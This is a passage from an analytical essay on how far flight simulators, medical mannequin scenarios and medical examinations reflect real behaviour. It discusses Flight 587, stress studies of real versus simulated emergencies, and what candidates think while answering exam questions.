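Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether the simulator overstates or understates how often pilots continue into bad weather. They might continue more often in a simulator because cloud cannot kill them there, or less often because nobody is waiting for them to arrive. The share who continue in a simulator is therefore a poor estimate of the share who continue in real life, even if some pilots misread the weather for the same reasons in both.

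### Flight 587 and a habit from the simulator

The worry in all these studies is that pilots behave differently in a simulator than in the air. The crash of American Airlines Flight 587 raised the opposite worry, that a pilot had carried a habit from the simulator into a real airplane.

On November 12, 2001, an Airbus A300 took off from New York for Santo Domingo and met wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind another aircraft. The first officer responded with large movements of the pedals that control the rudder, a hinged panel on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. The fin broke off. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died, according to *Airbus, airline react to NTSB findings* (2007) in the trade publication AIN. The article quotes the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as saying that the forces had gone "beyond the ultimate design strength" of the fin.

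American Airlines put all its pilots through a course called the Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program in the late 1990s. FlightGlobal's *American's upset training* traces the idea to several accidents in which aircraft went out of control, especially the 1994 crash of a USAir Boeing 737 near Pittsburgh. The 737's rudder had swung over without any command from the pilots, who could in theory have recovered with the right training.

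One of the simulator exercises imitated wake turbulence. Captain David Ivey described it to the board in 2004, in *Operational Factors*. The simulated airplane rolled 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other way. During the first part of the roll, the software suppressed the effect of the controls without the pilots' knowledge, presumably so that everyone would reach a steep enough bank to practice recovering from it.

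Suppressing the controls could have taught pilots the wrong lesson. A pilot turns the control wheel to stop the roll and nothing happens. She turns it further and adds rudder, and at some point the software restores the controls and the airplane starts to recover. Because she cannot know about the suppression, she may conclude that the wheel is too weak in wake turbulence and that pushing hard on the pedals works. Ivey told the board that the suppression "may have conditioned" pilots to use the rudder. He also called the simulated turbulence unrealistic.

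This is clearly an artifact, because a real airplane responds to the pilot's controls from the start of a roll. Candidates can learn what earns marks from artifacts in medical examinations, but pilots may have learned how to fly from this one.

Ordinary flying would not have corrected the habit. Ivey noted that pilots mainly use the rudder at low speeds and may never have felt how an airplane responds to it at high speed. The course didn't tell them that the A300's pedals changed in sensitivity and range of travel as speed rose. Many pilots also believed that alternating the rudder from side to side was safe below a certain speed, and that a system limiting the rudder's movement would protect the airplane. A pilot who believed both would have had little reason to limit his or her use of the rudder.

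### What the board concluded

The board blamed the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" rudder inputs and listed the design of the rudder system and elements of the training program as contributing factors (Claims Journal, 2004). The order of the factors was contentious because Airbus was responsible for the first and American for the second. The staff draft had listed training first. The vice chairman proposed reversing the order, and the board agreed, with two members voting against, according to a footnote in the NTSB's safety recommendations.

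People had also raised concerns about the program's use of rudder. A document released by the FAA (2022) contains a warning that pilots trying to coordinate the rudder with a turn might use too much of it, which could delay recovery or even roll the airplane rapidly the other way if the wing is close to a stall.

The full report, NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), analyzes the first push on the pedals separately from the reversals that followed, although the whole series broke the fin. A habit learned in the exercise explains the first push more easily than the reversals. For the reversals, the investigators also considered the possibility that each of the first officer's corrections produced a motion that called for another correction. They treated his own way of reacting to wake turbulence as a separate question from his training.

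The NTSB also reviewed three other events in which Airbus tail fins had come under high loads. Two involved American Airlines, in 1997 and 2002, as one might expect if the training mattered. The third happened at Interflug in 1991, years before American's training program existed, so such loads could occur without it. Four events at two airlines are too few to separate the effect of the training from that of the rudder design.

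Researchers could come closer by training some pilots with suppressed controls and others without, then surprising both groups with wake turbulence and recording how they use the pedals. This would show whether the habit forms, though only in another simulator. In *Negative transfer of training*, Landman, Mol and colleagues (2022) considered a similar concern about stall training in which pilots have to let a situation go wrong before they may respond.

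American's instructors would have had trouble spotting the problem from the outcome of the exercise, because a pilot who stamped on the rudder and brought the wings level had recovered, just like one who used the wheel. The two differed in their pedal movements and in the load those movements would have put on a real tail fin, and the simulator gave the pilots no feedback on load.

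## Mannequin emergencies and the agreement to treat the patient as real

A flight simulator can copy a cockpit almost exactly because a cockpit is a machine, but a mannequin is a much rougher copy of a patient. Some mannequins breathe, have a pulse and talk through a loudspeaker, but everyone in the room can see that they are plastic. Hospital staff who train on one have to choose to treat it as a person, and instructors usually ask them to agree to this before they start.

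### What a participant has to pretend

*Psychophysiological fidelity* (Peek, Moore and Arnold, 2023) examines simulated newborn emergencies at a British hospital. The instructor, a senior member of the neonatal team, told each participant that she would get feedback but that her performance would not be assessed. The participant then heard a handover with details such as the length of the pregnancy and how the labor had gone. She had to keep a baby mannequin warm, manage its airway, help it breathe and support its circulation. A debriefing followed. In simulation training, debriefings typically cover how people felt and why they made their decisions, as well as their technique.

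At almost every stage, the participant has to act on something she knows to be false. During the handover, she hears the history of a fictional mother. She then warms a mannequin that cannot get cold. She usually can't tell by looking whether the baby is turning blue, because the mannequin's skin doesn't change color. In the debriefing, she has to explain her decisions as if a baby's life had depended on them.

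Some of these pretenses hardly matter, since wrapping a doll takes much the same movements as wrapping a baby, but others change the task. Kauppi, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring realism in high-fidelity ambulance simulation*, interviewed sixteen Swedish ambulance clinicians who had treated an actor playing a breathless patient. They had to ask a facilitator out loud for her temperature. One clinician said that he normally holds a patient's wrist and listens to her breathing while he talks to her, without mentioning it, but in the simulation he had to say these checks aloud. That may turn a habit into a deliberate step, and an observer would then see the clinician work more methodically than he does in real emergencies.

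### The fiction contract

The fiction contract is the agreement between instructors and participants to act as if a simulation were real. In *Establishing a Safe Container for Learning in Simulation*, Rudolph, Raemer and Simon (2014) write that instructors agree to make the situation as real as they reasonably can and to admit what they could not reproduce, and participants agree to do what they can to act as if everything is real. *Infant Trauma Management in the Emergency Department*, which describes a training exercise, includes the technical staff in the agreement and notes that everyone acknowledges throughout that the situation is not real.

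Some training centers put the contract in writing. In its *Healthcare Simulation Fiction Contract* (2020), Icahn School of Medicine asks learners to suspend judgment about realism and to treat the simulated patient with the care and respect due to a real one. It also asks them to "try to understand the goals of the learning session and behave accordingly" when the simulation visibly differs from reality.

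That advice is sensible for teaching but causes trouble for measurement, because participants who follow it work out what the instructors want and then do it. Psychologists concerned about demand characteristics try to prevent this. A doctor who gives a mannequin oxygen might be responding to its condition, or she might have noticed that the session is about breathing.

The idea of a fiction contract comes from literary theory. In the lecture slides *Simulation*, Dieckmann credits it to the novelist Umberto Eco and distinguishes it from the willing suspension of disbelief. A reader can suspend disbelief alone, but a contract needs two parties, who have to agree on things like people's roles and where the scenario begins and ends.

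### Three accounts of what makes people act naturally

Dieckmann, Gaba and Rall developed this idea in a 2007 article that treats simulation as a social practice, something that people do together under shared rules. On this view, a mannequin does not produce behavior by itself. Dieckmann's slides express the relationship between a simulation and the real setting as

$$\text{Simulation} = (\text{Reality} - X) + Y$$

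where $X$ is whatever the simulation leaves out and $Y$ is whatever it adds. Designers who want more realism usually work on $X$, by buying a mannequin that sweats, for example. But $Y$ includes the instructor, the cameras and the discussion afterward, and none of these goes away when the mannequin improves. If this account is right, changing who watches or what the briefing promises should change how people behave, even with the same mannequin and the same case.

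Also in 2007, Rudolph, Simon and Raemer adapted Dieckmann's terms to distinguish three kinds of realism. Physical realism is how closely the simulation looks, sounds, feels and smells like the real thing. Conceptual realism is whether events follow plausibly from one another, so that a drug that raises blood pressure in real patients also raises it in the simulation. Emotional realism is whether people have the feelings they would expect in a similar real situation. This suggests that a participant can overlook rubber skin, but if the mannequin responds to treatment in a way that makes no medical sense, she can no longer reason about it as a patient.

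Kauppi's interviews partly support this. The clinicians tolerated imitation drug vials and an unfamiliar emergency bag. Not driving to the scene disrupted them more, because they use the drive to prepare on real calls. But one clinician also had trouble immersing himself because of a physical shortcoming, as he couldn't insert a needle. The clinicians described how the simulation felt, but the researchers did not compare the clinicians' treatment decisions with those on real calls.

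*The impact of contextualization on immersion in healthcare simulation* explains that critics find the term "fidelity" too imprecise because it can refer either to a simulator's physical properties or to how real it seems. Hamstra and colleagues (2014) propose replacing it with two terms, "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment". The second means roughly how well the demands of the simulated task match those of the real one. A foam block that looks nothing like a chest could be well aligned with the task of compressing one if it had the right stiffness. On this account, a cheap simulator should work as well as an expensive one whenever both make the same demands. *From Realism to Learner Engagement* (2026) cites studies in which people performed and made decisions similarly on simulators of differing fidelity. These findings fit the account, but people could behave similarly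 on two simulators and still behave differently on a hospital ward.

The term "psychological fidelity" is also confusing because it is defined in different ways. Here it means the degree to which a simulation evokes the thinking and feeling of the real task, regardless of how the simulation looks. The paper on contextualization uses a definition from Archer and colleagues, the degree to which a trainee perceives or accepts the simulation as real. A simulation can meet one definition without meeting the other. A doctor may reason as she would on the ward without ever forgetting that the patient is plastic, while another may be completely absorbed and behave unusually. In *'Overcoming and owning challenges'*, a study of learners in simulations, one participant said that the lifelike ward made him want to do "even more" for the patient. That is good for learning, but he may not work that way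 at the end of a night shift.

### Heart rates on the ward and beside the mannequin

Researchers have tried to measure psychological fidelity by comparing stress in real and simulated emergencies, much as others have compared pilots in the air and in simulators.

*Nível de estresse durante o atendimento às emergências* (Dias, 2015), a doctoral thesis from São Paulo, compared stress in 28 internal medicine residents during 16 real emergencies and 16 simulated ones. Dias recorded heart rate, blood pressure and two substances in saliva that can rise under stress, the enzyme alpha-amylase and the immune protein interleukin-1 beta. The residents also completed an anxiety questionnaire after each event. All the physical measures rose significantly in real emergencies, while only heart rate and interleukin-1 beta did in simulated ones. However, neither the sizes of the increases nor the anxiety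 scores differed significantly between the two settings. Dias concluded that simulation can create high psychological fidelity, equivalent to that of a real emergency room.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. With 16 events in each setting, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation, which is large. If 28 residents account for the 32 events, at most four of them can have appeared in both settings, so Dias mostly compared different people.

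In *Simulation fails to replicate stress in trainees performing a technical procedure*, Baker, Bhalla and colleagues (2017) compared the stress of the same eight trainee anesthetists in real and simulated procedures. Each trainee performed anesthesia and inserted a breathing tube (intubation) twice, once on a patient in an operating room and once on a mannequin. Half did the real procedure first. The researchers estimated stress from small variations in the time between heartbeats, using a ratio that rises with stress. In the operating room, the average ratio rose from 2.97 at the start to 7.74 during intubation. In the simulation, it started higher and stayed roughly flat.

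Average stress over the whole procedure did not differ significantly between the real procedure and the simulation ($p = 0.20$), but the pattern of stress did ($p = 0.045$ for the interaction). A researcher who looked only at the average could have reported that the simulation reproduced real stress. After the real procedure, six of the eight trainees correctly named the step at which their bodies had been most stressed, but only one did so after the simulation.

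*Heart rate responses in critical care trainees during airway intubation* (Ji, Langley and colleagues, 2023) compared real intubations with simulated ones. Eighteen Australian doctors wore fitness trackers during 191 real intubations and then performed one each on a mannequin. At the moment of intubation, the median rise in heart rate was 16% of a doctor's working range in real cases and 26% in the simulation. The difference fell just short of significance ($p = 0.054$), and Ji and colleagues describe the responses as comparable.

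Their individual data make that hard to accept. They excluded one doctor as an outlier because his or her heart rate rose so much in the simulation. Of the other seventeen, twelve had a larger rise in the simulation, four had a larger rise with real patients, and one had no difference. A sign test counts only the direction of each difference, so an extreme value can't distort it and no one needs to be excluded. With the outlier included, the count is thirteen against four, which gives $p \approx 0.049$. This isn't strong evidence that the simulation was more stressful, but it supports that conclusion better than it supports the conclusion that the two settings were the same.

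Peek and colleagues asked participants how demanding they expected an emergency to be and how able they felt to manage it, each on a scale from 1 to 6. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives a score that is negative when someone rates the demands above their ability to manage them. Twelve clinicians provided scores for 51 real emergency calls and 10 simulations.

| Average score | Real | Simulated |
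|---|---|---|
| Ability minus demand, before | 0.88 | −0.10 |
| Ability minus demand, after | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| Anxiety (20 to 80), before | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Anxiety (20 to 80), after | 33.5 | 36.7 |

The clinicians felt less able to cope with the simulated emergencies than with the real ones, both before and after the event. They also reported more anxiety about the simulations, but the difference was not statistically significant at either point. The analysis of these scores treated the 61 events as independent even though they came from twelve people, so it probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

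Heart measurements in the same study showed similar stress before and during real and simulated events. Twenty minutes later, however, the clinicians had recovered further after simulations. Peek and colleagues suggest that the debriefing may have helped. Clinicians may also have recovered more slowly after real events because they were still worried about the baby.

### Why the studies disagree

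Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Baker and colleagues compared each stage of the procedure with a recording made just before the procedure, when the trainees were already tense about the simulation. A high starting point leaves less room for a rise. Ji and colleagues used a baseline from the doctors' clinical work for both settings, so nerves before the simulation added to the rise they measured. For example, if a hypothetical doctor's heart rate were 70 beats a minute during ordinary work, 95 while she waited for a simulation, and 110 as she inserted the tube, Baker's method would show a rise of 15 beats a minute and Ji's a rise of 40.

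The studies also differed in how closely they matched the difficulty of the real and simulated cases. Baker and colleagues used an uncomplicated case in both settings. Ji and colleagues expected most of the real intubations to be planned procedures, but their mannequin represented a patient who was getting worse, in a scenario meant to be challenging. Their doctors' hearts may have beaten faster in the simulation simply because the case was harder.

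Experience may matter too, as it did for the pilots who refueled in midair. Some of Ji's doctors had performed fewer than 100 intubations and others more than 1,000. The researchers suggest that the same scenario could have seemed complex to the novices and simple to the others, but eighteen people are too few to check this.

Dias and Scalabrini-Neto (2017), in *Acute stress in residents playing different roles during emergency simulations*, assigned sixteen residents to play doctors or nurses. They found no significant difference in how much heart rate rose, even though a doctor in charge has more to answer for than an assistant. The median rise was 70.5% for the doctors and 53.0% for the nurses ($p = 0.35$). All the "nurses" were really doctors, so the study provides little evidence about how stressed actual nurses are.

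The choice of marker can also affect the result. In Dias's thesis, measures of stress correlated poorly with one another. *Cortisol and alpha-amylase as stress response indicators during pre-hospital emergency medicine training* reports that alpha-amylase rose during each of five consecutive scenarios, while cortisol, which responds more slowly, fell gradually over the session and changed little in response to each scenario. A researcher who measured only cortisol might have concluded that the emergencies were not stressful.

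The explanation that matters most for validity is that participants in a simulation know someone is watching. Peek's clinicians usually answered real calls without an observer, but in the simulation a senior colleague who supervised them day to day stood beside them. She had promised not to assess them, but Peek and colleagues cite research in which student paramedics regarded every simulation as an assessment, whatever anyone told them. Rudolph and colleagues point out that being observed usually raises arousal. Observation can improve performance, or worsen it if people feel threatened.

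### Stress about what?

Suppose that a study found exactly the same heart rates in real and simulated emergencies. It would still not follow that the simulation is valid, because the stress could have different sources:

$$\text{stress} = \text{worry about the patient} + \text{worry about being judged} + \text{other causes}$$

A doctor's heart rate might rise by 25 beats per minute both on the ward and beside a mannequin, but for different reasons. On the ward, 20 of those beats might come from worry about the patient and 5 from worry about her colleagues' opinion of her, while beside the mannequin the figures could be reversed. The two worries could lead to different decisions. She may call a senior doctor early if she is afraid for the patient, but if she is afraid of looking incompetent, she may put off the call or run through a checklist aloud so that the observer hears it. Some of Kauppi's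 clinicians thought they had talked more and worked more slowly than they would on a real call, and one thought people check things off faster in a simulation.

A difference in stress doesn't necessarily mean that people behave differently, either. Baker and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Manser and colleagues, which found that anesthetists' patterns of activity in a simulator were comparable to those in an operating room. If that holds for the procedure Baker's trainees performed, people can do much the same things in both settings while their stress follows a different course. The pilots in Landman's stall experiment had equal rises in heart rate but responded very differently. Researchers who want to know whether decisions carry over from a simulation therefore have to compare the decisions people make in both settings.

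Few researchers have done this with real patients. Oriot, Trigolet and Kessler (2020), in *Stress*, followed residents who performed lumbar punctures (drawing fluid from the spine with a needle) on simulators and on children. The researchers concluded that scores and success rates in the simulator were not enough to predict success with patients, and that stress might differ between the two settings and affect the outcome.

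More stress in a simulation could also make capable people look worse than they are. In *Relationship between acute stress and clinical performance in medical students*, a study of 50 students in a simulated procedure, those who reported more stress showed poorer technical competence. Stress may have impaired them, or the weaker students may have had more reason to be nervous. If stress was the cause, a simulation that makes people afraid of being judged will underestimate what they can do on the ward. Peek and colleagues raise this concern about using simulation for high-stakes assessments.

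An experiment could separate worry about the patient from worry about being judged. Researchers would give everyone the same mannequin and case, with a senior doctor watching half the participants and a fellow trainee running the session for the rest. If the second group were much less stressed, most of the first group's stress had come from being judged. Peek and colleagues recommend studying peer-led simulations for a similar reason. The researchers should also record what participants do, including when they call for help, and ask them afterward what worried them. Debriefings already produce this kind of response-process evidence, though participants may be reluctant to tell an instructor that they mainly feared her judgment.

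### Refusing to play along

Some participants never accept the fiction. Rudolph and colleagues describe people who withdraw from a simulation or mock it. The researchers also observe that participants who feel they did badly tend to blame the simulation for being unrealistic, which protects their self-image as competent professionals.

Complaints about realism are difficult to interpret. A doctor who says she missed the falling oxygen level because the monitor looked wrong may be identifying a real artifact or making an excuse. If researchers exclude everyone who rated the scenario as unrealistic, they may exclude the people who performed worst and overestimate how well the rest of the profession would do. Asking for realism ratings partway through, before participants know how the case turns out, would reduce the problem but interrupt the scenario.

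### Waiting for the twist

Other participants accept the patient as real but still don't behave normally, because they expect something to go wrong. Some of Kauppi's clinicians had trained on scenarios that grew steadily more complicated. They expected a "twist" this time too, so they adjusted their approach and stayed prepared for it, but the case was ordinary. Ji and colleagues saw heart rates rise for longer before simulated intubations than before real ones, and Baker and colleagues found stress already high at the start. Both suggest that participants may have expected a bad outcome, but this is a guess based on heart recordings, whereas Kauppi's evidence comes from what people said.

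A participant can expect a trap without breaking the fiction contract. She may treat the actor exactly as she would a patient and still know that instructors seldom build a scenario around somebody who needs only reassurance. Her estimate of how likely a hidden problem is therefore starts higher, and the same evidence leads her to a different conclusion. Suppose that one breathless patient in 100 has a rare complication, and that a certain faint sign is five times as common in patients who have it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by five:

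$$\text{on a real call: } \frac{1}{99} \times 5 = \frac{5}{99} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{probability} \approx 5\%$$

$$\text{in a simulation: } \frac{1}{1} \times 5 = 5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{probability} \approx 83\%$$

The second line assumes she thinks half of all scenarios contain the complication. The numbers are invented, but they show why a sensible clinician might investigate the sign in a simulation and ignore it on a real call. Simulated tests would then overstate how alert clinicians are to rare complications, as announced emergencies do with pilots, and also how often they order unnecessary investigations.

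Unlike the pilots who knew that a stall was coming, a clinician who expects a twist doesn't know what it will be, so she can't prepare a specific response. Looking for tricks may also take attention that she would have given a real patient. A more lifelike mannequin would not help, because she is suspicious of the person who wrote the scenario. Instructors could make expectations more realistic by including many cases in which nothing unusual happens, but training time is expensive, and few departments would want to use it that way.

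### Tricks, and patients who die without warning

Instructors can also try to counter learners' expectations by deceiving them. *Simulation-based education*, an article on deceiving learners with good intent, argues that a degree of deception is generally ethical because learners have consented to a realistic situation under the fiction contract, they cope better with surprises later, and a considerate debriefing can explain the deception and the reasons for it. The argument depends on instructors protecting learners' psychological safety, the sense that they can make mistakes without being humiliated.

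ICE Blog's *Trickery or training?* (2022) takes a stricter view of what the contract permits. It argues that instructors should be completely open about what is real and what is not, and it opposes tricks such as broken equipment and deliberately unhelpful colleagues when their only purpose is to toughen people up.

The two sides disagree about what participants have consented to. Someone who agrees to treat a mannequin as a patient has plausibly agreed that the patient may lie about his drinking or collapse without warning, since real patients do both. It is less clear that she has agreed to be misled about the exercise itself, for instance by an instructor who falsely says that nobody is assessing her. Rudolph and colleagues insist on absolute clarity about assessment because people cannot feel safe without it.

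Deception also makes measurement harder. The blogger felt tricked during one session and then "wondered what more deception the rest of the session might involve". A trick in one scenario can therefore make people wary in the next, so researchers can perhaps get a fairly natural response to a surprise only once from each person.

Instructors also disagree about whether to let a mannequin die unannounced. Those in favor can argue that real patients die without warning, and that if mannequins always survive, participants learn that nothing they do can end badly. Opponents worry that participants will leave distressed and blame themselves. The idea of conceptual realism suggests that the cause of death matters. If the mannequin dies because nobody treated its blocked airway, participants can learn from the death. If it dies whatever they do because the script requires it, good treatment has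 failed for no medical reason they could discover, and they may conclude that the case was rigged.

An instructor could also say in the briefing that patients in her scenarios sometimes die, without saying which ones. Each death would still surprise participants, but she would not have misled them about the rules. This would work only if most of her patients survived, because otherwise participants would come to expect a death, as they now expect a twist.

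## Medical examinations and what candidates think while answering

Instructors usually ask trainees about their thinking only after a mannequin scenario is over, when trainees may want to explain away their mistakes. Researchers who study medical examinations can ask sooner, by having candidates say what they are thinking as they work, questioning them after every few items, or requiring a written reason for each answer.

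### A stranger in the checkout line

A situational judgment test describes a scene from work or daily life and asks how a person should respond. Medical, pharmacy and nursing schools use such tests, sometimes to decide whom to admit. For *Situational judgment test validity*, Wolcott, Lobczowski and colleagues (2020) wrote a 12-question test of empathy and studied how people answered it. In one question, you are waiting to pay at a store before giving a presentation, and someone with sick children at home asks to go ahead of you. The question states that agreeing will definitely make you late. Candidates rank five responses, ranging from letting the person in to telling them to get in line like everyone else. In such tests, a ranking earns more points the closer it is to an answer key, usually set by experts.

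The researchers began with a four-stage model that Robert Ployhart had adapted from work on how people answer surveys. In comprehension, the candidate reads the scene and works out what the question requires. In retrieval, she recalls relevant knowledge and memories, such as a time when she was the one in a hurry. In judgment, she uses these to weigh the options, and in response selection, she turns her opinion into a ranking. A language barrier or a wish to impress the assessor can distort any of the four stages.

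Fifteen pharmacy students and fifteen practicing pharmacists took the test while thinking aloud. The interviewer said only "keep talking", and only after more than five seconds of silence. In a cognitive interview afterward, the interviewer asked participants how they had understood eight of the questions and why they had ranked the responses to each as they did.

The interviews supported all four stages and added two activities to the first. Participants often looked for an objective in the scene, such as calming a patient or getting information, and later ranked the responses by how well they would achieve it. One student found a question difficult because it had no visible "end game". Participants also made assumptions when they thought a scene lacked detail, for instance about how urgent it was or whether a patient was telling the truth. One student assumed that letting the stranger go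 first probably wouldn't make you late, although according to the question it will.

### Judgment or test-reading

A pharmacist with an upset patient at the counter has to decide what she is trying to achieve, so a candidate who looks for an objective isn't necessarily gaming the test. A useful way to sort candidates' thoughts is by whether they would also help at work. One pharmacist remembered being called to a patient whose infusion had been running at the wrong rate, a memory that would be as useful at work as in the test. One student noticed that the options followed a pattern of acknowledging, asking, offering, telling and staying, which exists only in the written test. Another put down numbers at random because they didn't know the answer.

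Assumptions are harder to classify. Pharmacists also make them at work, but they can check them by asking the patient another question, whereas a candidate has to guess. Suppose that two candidates are equally considerate, but one assumes that she will miss her presentation and the other assumes that she won't. They may rank the responses differently, and their empathy scores will then differ only because they interpreted the scenario differently. Test designers make these differences in interpretation more likely when they keep scenarios short to avoid overloading candidates.

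Candidates are asked what they *should* do, so even a candidate who reads the scene as its designers intended shows only that she knows the right answer. One student had trouble separating the right answer from what he or she would actually do. Wolcott and colleagues describe the test as a measure of knowledge, and it would be a mistake to treat a high score as a prediction that a candidate will be kind to a rude customer.

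Participants rarely mentioned trying to please an assessor, but most of them forgot to imagine, as they were supposed to, that the test was for admission to a health program. Nothing depended on their scores, and the only reward was the students' chance of winning a $25 gift card. Real applicants have a strong reason to work out what a question measures. Most of these participants could not reliably tell that the questions measured empathy, even when the interviewer asked, but a preparation course could have told them. The study is therefore good evidence of how people read such questions, but weak evidence of how applicants try to impress assessors. It also doesn't show how much any of this affects scores, because the revised model includes every factor that came up even once.

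### Reasons that matched the experts' almost every time

*Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2020) reports much tidier results. A script concordance question gives a short case, adds one fact, and asks whether the fact makes a diagnosis, investigation or treatment more or less likely or appropriate, on a scale from −2 to +2. In one example, a 45-year-old man arrives at the emergency department with chest pain and shortness of breath, and the student decides whether swelling in one leg makes a blood clot in the lung more likely. An answer earns a full mark if most of the expert panel chose it, part of a mark if only a minority did, and nothing if no expert did.

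At an Australian medical school, 209 students took online practice tests of 11 to 15 such questions and wrote a reason for every answer. The reasons agreed with the experts' for 1,673 of the 1,679 answers that earned full marks and for 696 of the 700 that earned part of a mark. Nearly all the answers that earned no marks came with faulty reasoning. If the written reasons show how the students chose their answers, almost nobody earned marks by luck or a trick.

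A reason someone gives after choosing may be a rationalization, though, because she can work out what would justify her answer instead of remembering how she chose it. Suppose a student picks +2 because a swollen leg sounds like a detail examiners would include on purpose. When asked to explain her answer, she writes that a clot may have formed in the leg and traveled to the lung. Her explanation is correct and matches what the experts wrote, but it isn't how she got her answer. Wan and colleagues had students write their reasons before marking the scale, which rules out this problem only for students who hadn't already made up their minds while reading the case.

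Researchers could test for rationalization by asking some students to justify an answer that somebody else had picked. If those reasons agreed with the experts' as often as the reasons students gave for their own answers, the agreement would show that students know the medicine, but it wouldn't show how they choose their answers.

A more specific reason to doubt the 99% figure is that the marks depend on whether a student picks +1 or +2, and an explanation of why a swollen leg suggests a clot doesn't explain that choice. The students' reasons matched the experts' about equally often for full marks (99.6%) and part marks (99.4%). They therefore show that students understood which way the evidence pointed, but not that they weighed it as the experts did. Wan and colleagues propose focus groups on how students choose between the points of the scale. Wan also coded the reasons alone, and someone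 who knows that an answer earned full marks may read a vague reason generously. A second coder who couldn't see the marks would have helped.

The students' reasons were more clearly useful for finding bad questions. In one question, a man has had pain in his upper abdomen for three days, and students had to say whether relief from antacids makes it more or less appropriate to examine his stomach with a camera. The experts' usual answer was "much less". According to Wan and colleagues, a "significant number" of students assumed that the pain was persistent or had come back, answered "more", and received no credit despite sound reasoning. This seems inconsistent with their overall count, which includes only three answers of that kind, unless they excluded the faulty question. These students had filled a gap in the scenario, as Wolcott's participants did. Wan's team closed the gap by adding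 that the man had never had similar pain before.

### What a request for reasons leaves out

Students who have to write a clinical reason for their answer are unlikely to write that they ruled out the extreme options and guessed. In *Exploring examinee behaviours as validity evidence for multiple-choice question examinations*, Surry, Torre and Durning (2017) asked three medical students, five residents and six staff physicians a more open question, and their answers covered more than medicine. Each participant answered fifteen timed questions about patients in sets of five, and after each set described what they had been thinking.

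The researchers sorted the descriptions into clinical reasoning, test-taking behavior and reactions to the question itself. The clinical reasoning included deliberate analysis and quicker, more intuitive judgments, as the theory they used predicts for doctors with real patients. But some of the test-taking behaviors seemed "inauthentic" to them. For example, a candidate might reject four diagnoses and choose the fifth without being able to defend it, but doctors aren't given a list of five diagnoses when they see a real patient.

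Surry and colleagues took the match between candidates' thinking and clinical reasoning as some support for interpreting scores as a measure of clinical reasoning. That seems right, but the same person can reason clinically on one question and eliminate options on the next. The meaning of the score depends on how many marks each behavior earns, and they left the relationship between these behaviors and performance to later research. Eliminating options does little harm if it earns marks on the same questions as clinical reasoning, but if it earns them mainly where clinical reasoning fails, the examination will make the weakest candidates look safer than they are.

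In a test called Video Commentary, surgical trainees earn marks for talking about a video, and educators intend the score to reflect how well developed a trainee's mental picture of an operation is. In *Response Process Validity Evidence for Video Commentary Assessment in Surgery*, Yeh, Mukhtar and colleagues (2022) interviewed 48 surgical residents about how they approached the test. Most had understood its purpose, but they used different strategies, concentrating on speed, collecting points, logic or relevance. On a scale from 1 to 6, they agreed most strongly that the score reflected an ability to speak quickly (5.0), ahead of thinking quickly (4.5) and knowing anatomy (4.4).

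These ratings are opinions about the test, and residents could be wrong about what earns a high score. Even wrong opinions can change behavior, since a resident who thinks speed counts will talk fast. Junior residents tended to name facts, while senior residents gave fuller descriptions. If the scoring counts facts, a senior resident who spends her time explaining how the steps fit together could score lower than a junior who lists what is on the screen.

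### Does talking change the thinking?

All these studies rely on what people say about their own thoughts, which many psychologists once dismissed as evidence. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) sets out conditions under which such reports can be trusted. It distinguishes three levels of speech by how much extra work the speaker has to do.

At the first level, people say aloud words already in their minds, as when a candidate murmurs "chest pain, swollen leg". At the second, they have to put something into words, such as a mental image of a blocked vessel. At the third, they have to select or work out something they would not otherwise have attended to. Asking a candidate why she rejected pneumonia usually calls for third-level speech, because she may never have considered her reasons. Ericsson and Simon predict that only third-level speech changes how people think. They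 also argue that reports go wrong mainly when researchers ask for information that people never attended to and so have to infer instead of remember. They cite work by Nisbett and Wilson in which people explaining their own behavior identified its causes no better than onlookers did.

The wording of a question therefore matters a lot. If a researcher asks a candidate whether she broke a problem into smaller goals, her yes is weak evidence that she did, because she can say it without consulting her memory. If she names the goals unprompted and they fit the rest of her work, it is hard to explain how she could have done so without having used them.

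By this standard, Wolcott's think-aloud sessions were well designed, because the interviewer only prompted participants to keep talking. The cognitive interviews were riskier because participants explained their rankings after the test, and these interviews supplied the main evidence for the finding about objectives and assumptions. A participant who had ranked a response first because it felt right could have come up with an objective only when questioned. Some of the quoted assumptions, such as "I'm going to assume it's urgent", do at least sound like thoughts participants had while answering.

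Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, tested the prediction by combining 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who spoke during a task with people who did the same task silently. For plain thinking aloud, the correlation between speaking and performance was −0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. If the groups are of equal size, this can be converted into standard deviations:

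$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}} = \frac{2 \times (-0.03)}{\sqrt{1 - 0.0009}} \approx -0.06$$

On an examination where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, thinking aloud would lower a candidate's score by about 0.6 of a point. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing, however, performed better than those who worked silently. Every kind of speaking tended to slow people down.

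An average near zero can still hide effects on particular tasks. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) found that thinking aloud changed accuracy on two of four tasks, simple addition and a choice between gambles. When the researchers instead asked people about their thoughts afterward, they found substantial forgetting or fabrication on all four. Researchers must therefore choose between a method that may affect performance and one that may produce a false account of it. Criminologists who ask burglars to talk through a break-in face the same choice.

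The result on explaining also bears on Wan's study, because the students wrote a reason for every answer, which may have made them more accurate than they would be in an ordinary examination. They averaged 69% on the practice tests and 67% on the real examination later, so any gain was probably small, though the comparison is loose because the questions differed and the students had received feedback in between. Asking volunteers in an uplift trial to justify each step could similarly make them better at the task than the people they represent.

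None of this establishes whether think-aloud reports are complete. Fox and colleagues show that thinking aloud usually doesn't change performance, but a candidate can perform as usual without mentioning the trick she used to get the answer.

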